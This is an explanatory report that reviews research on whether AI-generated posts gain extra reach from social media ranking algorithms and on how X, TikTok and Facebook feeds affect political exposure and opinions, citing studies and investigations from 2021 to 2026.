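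Newer models persuade better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 19,145 people in total. Support for the same immigration policy rose by 20.3 points after a conversation with a chatbot and by 13.5 after a campaign video. If the chatbot's advantage lasted in full, the cheapest conversation would cost about $32 per persuaded voter, still more than four times $7. But Chen, Kalla and Le measured opinions straight after the conversation, so the larger effect may not last.

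The spending in the 2025 study supports Kapoor and Narayanan's main point, since making the model cheaper would have saved almost nothing. But this evidence covers only advertisements and invited conversations, where a campaign pays for every person it reaches. Both studies leave open whether posting large amounts of AI-generated content on social media would work better. A campaign that posts in a feed doesn't pay for views, because the platform shows posts to more people when they do well.

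### A thousand tries at one hit

A recommender system that shows new posts to a few people, and to more if they react, gives each post a free chance at a large audience. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar point in 2023, writing that on an app like TikTok it matters what the content is, not who created it, and that some synthetic videos had already drawn tens of millions of views. They were writing about entertainment, but the point weakens their claim that AI does nothing to reduce the cost of distribution, because a campaign that can make more posts gets more free chances.

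Suppose each post has a 0.1% chance of taking off. That matches the chance that a randomly chosen Kuaishou video with at least one view is in the top 0.1%, the group that took more than half of all views. The chance that at least one of n posts takes off is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

Ten posts give a 1% chance, 100 give about 10%, and 1,000 give 63%. A well-funded campaign could always afford 1,000 hand-written posts, which cost only $440. Almost anyone can afford 1,000 AI-generated posts, which cost $10.

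Even a widely viewed post may persuade few people. The most successful post in the earlier example drew 29,400 views. It would persuade about 15 people at a rate of 0.0005 people per view, and about 200 at a rate of 0.007. Those numbers would matter only in a very close local race.

The 63% figure also holds only if each post succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely for versions of one story. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that residents care about a hospital closure. If they do, each version has a 1% chance of taking off, and if they don't, no version has any chance. The average chance per post is still 0.1%, and ten posts still give a chance of about 1%. But 1,000 posts now give 10% instead of 63%, and 300 would have done almost as well. Demand limits the group's chance of success to 10%, however many versions it makes. A model can also invent 1,000 different stories, which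 could get the group past that limit.

Platforms also filter out bulk posting. If filters catch 900 of 1,000 independent posts, the chance of a hit drops from 63% to about 10%. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* warns that AI may weaken this defence too, because a campaign could train a model to write text that passes as authentic. That would hurt platforms that judge posts mainly by their wording, and smaller ones would probably have the most trouble, according to the article. Large platforms also check IP addresses, account details and user behaviour, none of which changes when a model rewrites a post. If those checks expose the accounts, the campaign can lose all 1,000 posts at once, however varied they are.

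Rivals can use the same tools. If everyone posts 100 times as much while the number of hits stays the same, each post's chance of becoming a hit falls from 0.1% to 0.001%. A campaign then needs 1,000 posts to get the 1% chance that ten used to give, and one that still makes ten posts has a 0.01% chance. So when AI use is widespread, the campaigns that use it gain little over each other, but those that don't fall behind, as do residents who write their own posts.

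A campaign that posts in volume can also learn from its failures, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the first 100 posts show that residents ignore pictures of boarded-up doors but react to pictures of crying nurses. The group can then use nurses in the other 900. If that raises the chance per post to 0.3%, those 900 posts have a 93% chance of producing at least one hit, again assuming independence. Goldstein and colleagues expected this kind of cheap testing, which turns a saving on production into extra reach.

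Only measurements of real feeds can show how much reach AI-generated posts get in practice. The size of an operation is a poor guide. X has taken down a network of 200,000 accounts, for instance, which could publish many posts but may have had few readers. Renée DiResta, who co-wrote the 2023 report with Goldstein, wrote in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026) that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still uncertain whether the campaigns change what the public thinks.

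Some propaganda campaigns may not be trying to persuade people. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, describe Russian operations as aiming mainly to change what people talk about. Researchers at Clemson University studied one of these operations, Storm-1516, by following its made-up stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, through social media and into Google searches. Searches measure something between reach and persuasion, since a person who looks up a rumour has probably come across it but may not believe it. If the goal is to get people talking, the chance that each view persuades someone matters much less, and even people who share a story to mock it help it spread.

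## Do feeds give AI-generated posts more reach than other posts?

On X, misleading posts that contain AI-generated material get about 12% more impressions than other misleading posts, after researchers account for who posted them and their topic. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from X's ranking.

The estimate comes from *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* by Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025). They collected 82,076 X posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that had a Community Note rated helpful by users of differing views. They used a language model to find the posts that a note described as AI-generated. There were 6,024 of these, or 7.3% of the total. The table shows how much more reach they got than the rest of the sample.

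| Measure | Raw difference | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | +40.2% | +12.3% |
| Reposts | +16.9% | +15.9% |
| Likes | +47.8% | +19.3% |

The adjustment holds constant the post's topic, tone, believability, harmfulness and media type, the month, and several facts about the author, such as follower count and verification. It removes more than two thirds of the gap in impressions, because the two groups of posts differ in many ways. The AI-generated posts were almost twice as likely to be about entertainment, and about 87% of them had an image or video, compared with 70% of the others.

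A language model rated 77% of the AI-generated posts as low in believability, compared with 62% of the other posts. Some of the extra views therefore went to posts that were less likely to persuade anyone.

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, asked how often AI-generated material turns up among the biggest hits. They used more than 150,000 pairs of a Community Note and the post it referred to, all about images or videos. They called a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for that month, with images and videos counted separately. For each type of misleading media they then calculated

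virality share = (the type's share of viral posts) / (the type's share of all posts)

A value of 1 means a type is as common among the hits as it is overall. AI-generated images averaged 1.56 and AI-generated videos 1.25. Edited media were close to 1, at 1.02 for images and 1.13 for videos. Real media with false captions were slightly below 1, at 0.91 for images and 0.97 for videos.

But real media with false captions were far more common to begin with, making up 60.2% of the images and 75.6% of the videos, compared with 16.3% and 12.8% for AI-generated material. Multiplying each share by its virality share gives a rough estimate that about 25% of viral images would be AI-generated and 55% would be real pictures with false captions. For videos, the figures would be 16% and 73%. The group attacking the mayor could put a false caption on an old photograph of a closed hospital in another city,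 without using an image generator.

### The trouble with flagged posts

Both studies include only posts that somebody flagged, and people are unlikely to flag a post that hardly anyone has seen. This may affect AI-generated and other posts differently, which could skew the comparison. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the median time to a first note was 11.7 hours for AI-generated images and 9.4 hours for real images with false captions. If AI fakes need more viewers before someone recognises them, the flagged ones will be unusually popular, even if the average AI-generated post isn't. The most convincing fakes may be missing from the data, or may be counted as ordinary misinformation because the note didn't mention AI.

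Both studies also compare misleading AI-generated posts only with other misleading posts. They don't show how AI-generated posts do against accurate ones, or how harmless AI-generated posts do against harmless posts by people.

The other problem is that a count of views or likes reflects both the ranking algorithm's choices and the audience's, as with the vaccine links on Facebook. These sometimes differ, as in the data from Drolsbach and colleagues, where verified accounts got many more impressions than similar unverified accounts but fewer likes and reposts. This suggests that X was boosting verified accounts regardless of how people reacted.

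AI-generated posts don't show that pattern, because their likes and reposts rose slightly more than their impressions did. They drew about 3% more reposts (1.159 / 1.123) and 6% more likes per impression. This suggests that viewers enjoyed the posts a little more, rather than that the system pushed them on people who didn't want them. The evidence is weak, though, because each figure comes from a separate statistical model, and a system that is good at finding the right viewers for a post would also raise its likes per impression.

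### Ordinary posts on LinkedIn

A LinkedIn study, *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026), avoids the flagging problem. It used a detector to score 995,629 public posts from 0 to 1 by how heavily AI had shaped the text. It compared posts by the same author, so that a famous author's large audience couldn't distort the result. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the author's other posts drew 1.5% more reactions and comments. Scores typically varied by about 0.13, so the usual difference in engagement was around 2%.

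Almost all of the association between AI use and higher engagement came from features that an author could copy without AI. AI-assisted posts were longer and had fewer links, and both features were associated with higher engagement. Length accounted for 60% of the association between AI use and engagement, and links for 34%. After Wu and colleagues controlled for ten such features, AI use made no detectable difference to total engagement, although comments remained slightly higher. LinkedIn's ranking may favour long posts without links, or readers may prefer them. The data didn't include impressions, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

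The detector is also imperfect. It gave LinkedIn posts written before ChatGPT an average score of 0.39, compared with 0.50 for recent ones, so a high score partly reflects a style some people already used.

Wu and colleagues also followed authors over several months. The 6,616 authors whose average score rose by at least 0.1 got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of the period and posted 10.7% more often. Together, that is about 17% more total engagement, roughly two thirds of it from posting more. Authors whose scores barely changed posted 5.7% less often. People who decide to build an audience might start using AI and post more at the same time, so AI may not have caused the increase. But if it did, it contributed more by raising the number of posts than by raising engagement per post.

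### Getting paid for views

AI slop is the clearest case of ranking algorithms distributing content that costs little to make, because its makers only need views, which platforms pay for directly, and don't have to persuade anyone. Li and Banks (2026) report in *Defective, Amplified, Contested* that, as of August 2026, TikTok's creator payment scheme required at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Most videos get far fewer, but one popular video is enough to meet that requirement. An AI-generated story about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white cat has had 186.5 million views.

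A threshold like this encourages people to copy whatever worked last time and to make many low-effort attempts, which makes it more likely that one will succeed as long as they don't all fail for the same reason. Facebook does little to discourage this through ranking. According to Li and Banks, one of its vice presidents has said that the company treats slop the same as content made by people.

AI-generated political videos can draw large audiences. *The AI 'news' accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* (Tani, 2026) described YouTube channels that used AI narration and stock pictures to claim that the economies of states run by Democrats were collapsing. One video, which falsely said the bank Wells Fargo was leaving California for Florida, had nearly 300,000 views. Another channel claimed that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California, and Donald Trump posted two of the channel's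 clips in January 2026. Many similar channels got little attention and soon stopped posting.

A month later, Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, traced about a dozen channels where real people read near-identical scripts that appeared to be at least partly AI-written. Seven channels had used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold". Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made videos, counted 45 million views and more than 90,000 comments across the network, and thought most of the commenters were real.

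Tani linked the channels to Virelox, a company that had advertised for hosts at $26 a video. Its founder replied that Virelox was an independent publisher with more than 50 staff and did no work for campaigns or paying clients. Riddance believed that the network used real people to avoid YouTube's AI labels. The hosts were probably among its larger costs, since a script costs almost nothing to generate. At an illustrative rate of $2 per 1,000 views, a video would need 13,000 views to cover its host. The network's video about celebrities leaving New York had 474,000 views, which would bring in $948.

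Such a business can follow its audience closely. One host first appeared on a channel that attacked Trump. When fewer of its videos caught on, the channel stopped posting, and a few weeks later he was on a pro-Trump channel attacking Democrats. According to the network's own figures, about 80% of the viewers of one anti-Democratic channel were over 55 and about 80% were men. The makers seem to have found an audience that wanted these videos and given it more of them. YouTube's ranking helped them find that audience, but we can't tell from these figures whether the viewers would have watched something else under a different ranking.

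Virelox's founder also claimed to have found a weakness in the ranking algorithm. He wrote on X that if 26 accounts posted the same hashtag within ten minutes, the algorithm would treat the subject as breaking news and promote it, and said he had tested this nine times. If he is right, a campaign could get more reach for each post just by controlling many accounts. But he was selling the ability to go viral, so his word isn't enough to establish the claim.

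Other networks have reportedly had many more views. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated group of channels with synthetic newsreaders and invented headlines about the war in Ukraine. In Britain, more than 150 channels that attacked the Labour Party had 1.2 billion views in 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *YouTube channels spreading fake, anti-Labour videos viewed 1.2bn times in 2025* (2025).

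These totals show that mass-produced political videos can reach a very large audience, but not that YouTube favours them, because there is no comparable figure for political channels that work without AI. The totals also come from networks that investigators noticed, which are likely to be the successful ones. The reach can end suddenly. *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (Tani and Massara, 2026) reported that YouTube had acted against channels from the September investigation within days. Virelox's founder had written earlier that he lost 95% of his channels in one month and carried on.

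### How much slop do platforms show?

Counting what new users see avoids the bias towards famous cases. Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, found that low-quality AI-generated videos made up more than 20% of what YouTube's algorithm showed to new users, according to Tani's August report. New accounts are useful for this because they have no history for the algorithm to learn from, but that also makes them a poor guide to what long-time users see.

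*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), from the research group AI Forensics, gives a more carefully documented count, but of search results. The researchers looked at the first 30 results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram, using accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland. None of the hashtags, which included #trump, #health and #history, was specific to AI content. Two people judged each post separately and discussed any disagreements. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery. On Instagram, only 13 different posts did.

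The share of AI-generated material depended heavily on the subject. On TikTok it ranged from 18% to 40% for history, depending on the country and date, and from 3% to 17% for health. More than 80% of the AI-generated material on TikTok came from accounts that posted almost nothing else and appeared to automate at least part of the work.

Even if a quarter of the search results are AI-generated, that doesn't mean TikTok favours such videos, because it depends on their share of the relevant uploads. The results would over-represent them if they made up 10% of those uploads and under-represent them if they made up 40%. Stanusch and colleagues found no strong link between AI-generated imagery and a video's place among the first 30, which is some evidence against a preference. However, users sent these videos to other people about 15% more often than the rest, which is close to the 16% more reposts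 on X.

### Do the models prefer machine-written text?

A ranking system could favour AI-generated text even if readers had no preference, because of how its models were trained to score text. The best evidence comes from neural retrievers, models that turn a search query and each passage of text into lists of numbers and return the passages whose numbers best match the query's. X's Phoenix finds posts from accounts a user doesn't follow in much the same way, using the user's history instead of a query.

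Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. Each collection contained passages by people and versions of them by a language model that were meant to have the same meaning. The researchers looked at the top five results and gave the result in position i a weight of

1 / log₂(1 + i)

so that higher positions counted for more. The score is the human-written share of the total weight minus the machine-written share. If machine-written passages took first, third and fifth place, they would have 64% of the weight, and the score would be 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28.

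Five of the retrievers had learned from relevance labels, which record the passages people judged to answer each query. All five had negative scores on all 14 collections, meaning they leaned towards machine-written text, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. The other eight retrievers gave mixed results, and one favoured human-written text on 12 of the 14 collections.

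Huang and colleagues then took three retrievers that had learned without labels and trained them on a large labelled collection. All three ranked machine-written text more favourably than before. One retriever's score went from 0.384, a strong preference for human writing, to −0.053 on the same collection. Since the underlying models hadn't changed, the labels are the likely cause.

Retrievers favor machine-written text partly because passages people mark as relevant tend to be smoother and to use slightly more specific words than the rest of a collection. Machine-written text has the same qualities, so a model that learns to associate them with relevance will also score it higher. These qualities can't fully explain the bias, because their correlations with the retrievers' scores were tiny, at around 0.03 or less. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by choosing training examples in which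 the relevant and irrelevant passages were more alike in style, and by removing the part of each list of numbers that reflected the difference.

Feeds learn from likes and viewing time, not from relevance labels, so this result doesn't directly apply to them. But the same thing could happen if AI-generated posts resemble posts that people have liked before. The LinkedIn posts had the length and lack of links already associated with high engagement, so a system that learned from past engagement might promote them before anyone had reacted to them.

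*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that older retrieval methods, which match keywords, do not consistently favor either AI-generated or human-written text. But many search engines also consider which sites link to a page, which may work against AI-generated text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The figure was 11.6% on the sites with the most links and 27.5% on those with the fewest. A search engine that ranks heavily linked sites higher should therefore show AI-generated text less often than its share of the web would suggest. This is inferred from where the text appears, not measured from search results.

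People can buy well-connected sites. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes a company that bought legitimate news sites and filled them with AI-generated articles. The owners say their sites get 50 million page views a month.

Different products can also treat the same sites differently. Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT's answers picked up a group of fake local news sites before the 2026 midterm elections, while Google's products avoided promoting them. The comparison concerns fake outlets, regardless of whether people or AI wrote their articles, but it suggests that a site's reputation can matter more than its prose.

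### What would settle the question?

Meta has come closest to a direct test. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a detector and ran it on every post with more than 500 views. They used it to find creators who posted excessive amounts of AI-generated content. They exempted those with high engagement and ranked the rest lower for new users and "marginal users", presumably people who seldom open the app. Other users kept the normal ranking for comparison. After six weeks, marginal users with the changed ranking were viewing 0.21% more than those without it.

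The gain suggests that the normal ranking had been showing these users slightly more slop than they wanted, so ranking can give slop more reach than the audience's taste explains. But the effect was very small, and the exemption left out the creators whose posts people engaged with most. The experiment also measured how much people used the app, not how much reach AI-generated posts had gained from the normal ranking.

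A platform could measure whether its ranking algorithm gives AI-generated posts more reach than audience taste explains. It would take a random sample of new posts, label which ones were AI-generated, and show each post to a few hundred randomly chosen users before the algorithm started distributing it. Those users' reactions would measure the audience's taste. The platform would then let the algorithm distribute the posts as usual and compare AI-generated and human-made posts that had done equally well in the random showing. Suppose both kinds got 5 likes per 100 random views, but the AI-generated posts went on to average 1,200 impressions and the human-made posts 1,000. The algorithm would then be giving AI-generated posts 20% more reach than taste could explain. If both averaged 1,000, any advantage that AI-generated posts had in the ordinary feed would come from the audience.

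The sample would have to be large, because a few posts get most of the views and could skew either group's average. The labels would also have to be accurate. About 11% of the posts that Meta's detector marked as AI-generated were not, and it missed about 15% of the posts that were AI-generated. Such errors make the two groups look more alike than they are, which could hide a real difference.

Researchers outside the platforms could test whether AI-generated posts get more reach. They could write harmless posts on ordinary subjects, have a model produce an equivalent of each one, assign the posts at random to new accounts with similar histories, and compare the impressions. This wouldn't rely on anyone to flag the AI-generated posts. But it would be weaker than a test run by a platform, because only the platform can show posts to people at random, which is necessary to tell whether the ranking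 or the audience was responsible for a difference in reach.

Either test should also measure each author's total reach, not only the average reach per post. An algorithm that treated every post identically would still give more of the feed to someone who used AI to post ten times as often, unless it limited the total reach of each author or group of accounts.

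## Do ranking algorithms favour political and unreliable content, and does that change opinions?

X's ranked feed shows people more political, hostile and right-leaning posts than a chronological feed would. In one large experiment, seven weeks of the ranked feed also moved people's views on several political issues slightly to the right, without changing which party they supported. The evidence on unreliable sources is more mixed.

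### What counts as amplification

Algorithmic amplification is the extra exposure that a kind of content gets from a ranking algorithm, compared with some baseline:

amplification = (exposure under the algorithm / exposure under the baseline) − 1

Suppose 12 of every 100 posts in a resident's ranked feed criticise the mayor, compared with 10 of every 100 in her chronological feed. The amplification is 12/10 − 1, or 20%. A negative figure means that the algorithm shows her less of a type of content than the chronological feed would.

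The best-known early measurement comes from *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), based on an experiment in which Twitter randomly assigned users to a ranked or a chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues compared how many people in each group saw tweets from 3,634 legislators in seven countries, counting a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. All the major parties reached more people through the ranked feed, and some had an amplification above 200%, which means an audience more than three times as large. A positive figure for one party doesn't show favouritism, because its rivals may have gained just as much. Comparing parties is more informative, and the ranked feed tended to amplify the right more than the left. When Twitter published the study, it noted that what people see depends on how they use the feed as well as on how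 the company designed it.

Measured amplification can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose 30 of every 100 posts in a left-leaning user's chronological feed lean left, because of the accounts she follows, and 30 of every 100 in her ranked feed do too. Compared with her chronological feed, the amplification is zero. But if only 20 of every 100 posts in a politically balanced user's ranked feed lean left, the amplification compared with that feed is 50%. Only the first comparison shows how switching to a chronological feed would change what she sees.

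A chronological feed contains no out-of-network posts, so researchers sometimes need to compare partisan accounts with balanced ones instead. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) did this in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, and added 1 to both exposure figures before dividing so that the formula would still work for authors who never appeared in the balanced feeds. This makes amplification look smaller for authors who appear rarely. For example, an author who appears three times per 1,000 posts in left-leaning feeds and once in balanced feeds has an amplification of 4/2 − 1 = 100%, while the plain formula gives 200%.

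Comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one can understate the algorithm's total influence, because ranking can affect both. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so past ranking has already shaped their chronological feeds. Ranking may also encourage people to write angrier posts, which then appear in both kinds of feed.

Audience behaviour can also look like a decision by the platform. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim, 2026) examined claims of "shadow bans", in which a platform secretly limits a post's reach, and found that a more engaged audience explained the differences in visibility better than suppression did.

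### Posts that people react to but don't want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) set out to separate what the algorithm chooses from what users choose. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each had come from.

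The study reports its results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores differ from one another. Tweets from the ranked feed were 0.24 SD more partisan and 0.24 SD more hostile to the other political side. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves the average tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The largest difference was in anger, which was 0.75 SD higher in the ranked feed's political tweets. That would put their average at about the 77th percentile.

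Participants also said how each political tweet made them feel about their own side and the other side. Tweets from the ranked feed left them feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side. These were reactions to single tweets, which might not lead to a lasting change in attitude.

Participants liked the ranked feed's tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 SD, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. So "demand" for political tweets can mean what people react to or what they say they want, and the ranked feed served the first better than the second.

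A feed built on what people say they want would still contain hostility. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated and picked the ten that person valued most. These were less angry and less partisan than the tweets in the ranked feed, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets by the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed. The result might differ with more than 20 tweets to choose from, since the pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

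Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found a similar conflict between reactions and values in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). They surveyed 715 American X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in the users' feeds for the same values. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to gain exposure from the algorithm than posts that matched them.

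The researchers attribute the effect to replies. People like posts they agree with but often reply to posts that annoy them, and X's formula gives a reply much more weight than a like. X has reduced this difference in weight since 2023, so the effect may have weakened.

The mismatch was larger for Democrats. The researchers suggested in Fast Company Middle East that Democrats object more strongly to the posts they reply to, which would lead the algorithm to show them more such posts. The exact reason is unclear, according to 404 Media (2026), which interviewed Epstein.

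### X around the 2024 election

Researchers could once get both versions of a real user's feed from Twitter's data service. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which uses data from before Twitter became X, notes that the service no longer offers this. Outside researchers now recruit volunteers to install a browser extension, or run "sock puppets", accounts that pose as ordinary users.

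*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to run sock puppet accounts on X, instead of the usual simple script. The researchers wrote 14 personas from census and survey data, each with an age, a hometown and a set of political views, and gave each persona 80 accounts. The model read every post and decided, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The 1,120 accounts browsed X's ranked and chronological feeds from 5 to 28 November 2024, so the researchers could compare the two feeds for each account.

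| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

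X's algorithm showed both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts more right-leaning posts than their chronological feeds did. Left-leaning accounts didn't get more left-leaning posts, so the algorithm wasn't simply giving people more of what they agreed with. Toxic posts increased sharply for left-leaning accounts but not for right-leaning ones, which fits Epstein and colleagues' finding about Democrats. Replying to posts can't be the whole explanation for this pattern, though, because these accounts could open a post's replies but never wrote any.

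A large percentage increase can be a small change in the number of posts. Across all accounts, toxic posts rose by 1.5 in every 100, from 3.9 to about 5.4. Political posts rose by a much smaller percentage, but by more than 5 in every 100, from 38 to about 43.

Morosini and colleagues also varied the age, gender or location available to X while keeping the persona's behaviour the same. These changes had little consistent effect on average, although the effects seemed to differ between personas.

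These results may not apply to real users or to other periods. GPT-4o played the users, and it may react to posts differently from the people it imitates. The researchers had also told it to take some action at least once every five posts, and every account was new. Donald Trump had just won the election, and if his supporters were unusually active, an algorithm that favours engaging posts would have shown more of theirs.

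Evidence from real users in a quieter period helps address both doubts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues had several hundred American volunteers install an extension in the summer of 2023 that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts were 19.9% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts were 3.1% more common. The figure for conservative posts is close to the 23.3% measured with the AI-run accounts more than a year later. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, probably because more than twice as many participants were Democrats as Republicans, but the algorithm narrowed the gap slightly.

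Ye and colleagues ran 120 simpler accounts on X from early October to mid-November 2024 and collected 9.79 million posts. Thirty of the accounts followed nobody and never liked anything, and X showed them more right-leaning than left-leaning authors. The accounts' own behaviour can't explain this skew, but other users' engagement might. The partisan accounts saw more of their own side and less of the other side than the balanced accounts did. This doesn't contradict the results from the AI-run accounts, which were compared with their own chronological feeds rather than with balanced accounts. A left-leaning account can see far more left-leaning posts than a balanced account does, but no more than its own chronological feed would show.

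The pattern isn't uniform even among posts from followed accounts. The *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, an earlier study with volunteers, found that Twitter amplified tweets from far-left friends by 21.8% for far-left users. But the study included only 51 such users, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 43%.

### TikTok around the 2024 election

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, compared what TikTok recommended to Democratic and Republican accounts. A comparison with followed accounts would mean little, because TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations. Each week from the end of April to November 2024, the researchers set up new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. They used each account to watch up to 400 videos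 from one party's supporters on the first day, then whatever TikTok recommended for the next six days. They completed 323 runs and collected more than 280,000 recommendations.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos that matched their politics than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side, mostly attacks on Democrats. Democratic accounts received attacks on Democrats at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts received attacks on Republicans at a rate of 5.8%. Both groups rarely received videos praising the other party.

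This comparison assumes that the two groups would see equal amounts of friendly and hostile content if the algorithm treated them alike, which may not be true. Republican supporters may have made more videos, or more watchable ones. Eight of the 12 channels used to signal to TikTok that an account was Democratic belonged to officeholders, while more of the Republican channels belonged to independent creators. An account that has watched politicians may get different recommendations from one that has watched influencers, regardless of party.

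Audience behaviour may also explain the partisan gap in TikTok's recommendations. In *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025) found that, among 51,680 political videos, toxic and partisan ones consistently drew more engagement. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether engagement could explain the gap, using 48 models in which likes, comments, views or follower counts determined what TikTok recommended. None of these public metrics could explain the whole gap. But TikTok also relies on whether people finish a video, which outsiders can't see, so audience behaviour remains a possible explanation.

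The researchers classified only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of the recommendations, and did not measure whether the imbalance changed anyone's opinion.

### Do feeds favour unreliable sources?

Findings about unreliable sources on X are less consistent than those about political slant. Ye and colleagues cite one study that found more low-credibility content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and another that found ranking gave people higher-quality news. Li and Gao found that low-credibility posts averaged far fewer impressions than high-credibility ones, but they had no baseline feed for comparison.

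Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers identify unreliable content, which is usually by the websites that posts link to. Several studies have found that ranked feeds contain fewer links than chronological ones. Suppose 100 posts in a chronological feed include 20 news links, two of them to low-credibility sites, and 100 posts in a ranked feed include ten news links, also with two to low-credibility sites. The low-credibility share of links doubles from 10% to 20%, while the share of all posts that link to low-credibility sites stays at 2%. Neither figure covers false posts without links, such as a fake photograph of a boarded-up hospital.

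There is clearer evidence that ranking reduces ordinary news. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, posts from news organisations were 58.1% less common in the ranked feed, while posts from political activists were 27.4% more common and entertainment posts 21.5% more common. Whether a post comes from an activist or a news organisation doesn't determine whether it is true. But if the group attacking the mayor posed as local activists, people using the ranked feed would be less likely to see the newspaper report that corrected the story.

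### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Audits show what a feed contains, but to learn how it affects people, researchers have to change some users' feeds and compare those users with others whose feeds stay the same.

During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the ranked feed with a chronological one for randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users, whom they surveyed for up to three months. These users spent less time on the platforms, and what they saw changed considerably, with more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the ranking algorithms favoured such content. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

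In a 2024 letter to *Science*, "Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?", Bagchi and colleagues challenged the interpretation of the experiment. Around the election, Meta had emergency ranking measures in force that were meant to limit misinformation. The ranked feed in the experiment may therefore have contained less misinformation than the one people had before and after. If so, the finding that the ranked feed contained less untrustworthy content may not hold at other times.

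The objection matters less for the result on attitudes. The experiment was still a fair comparison of the two feeds as they were in late 2020, and the chronological feed exposed people to different material. But the experiment can't show what Meta's usual ranking would have done, and a platform that can change its algorithm during a study can affect the result without the researchers knowing.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

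The Meta experiment switched people only from the ranked feed to a chronological one. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so Gauthier and colleagues could test switches in both directions without the company's help. They recruited X users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 had used the ranked one.

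About half of the people who started on the chronological feed switched to the ranked feed. By the end, 25.2% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Zelenskyy, and more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans tended to consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

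Testing many survey questions separately makes it likely that one will show an effect by chance, so the researchers also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (plausible range 0.04 to 0.21). On a bell curve, a shift of that size would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

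Switching the algorithm off changed the index by only 0.02 SD, and not in a liberal direction. That group was three times as large, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the difference. The reported statistics imply a plausible range of about −0.03 to 0.06 SD, which excludes a liberal shift as large as the conservative one.

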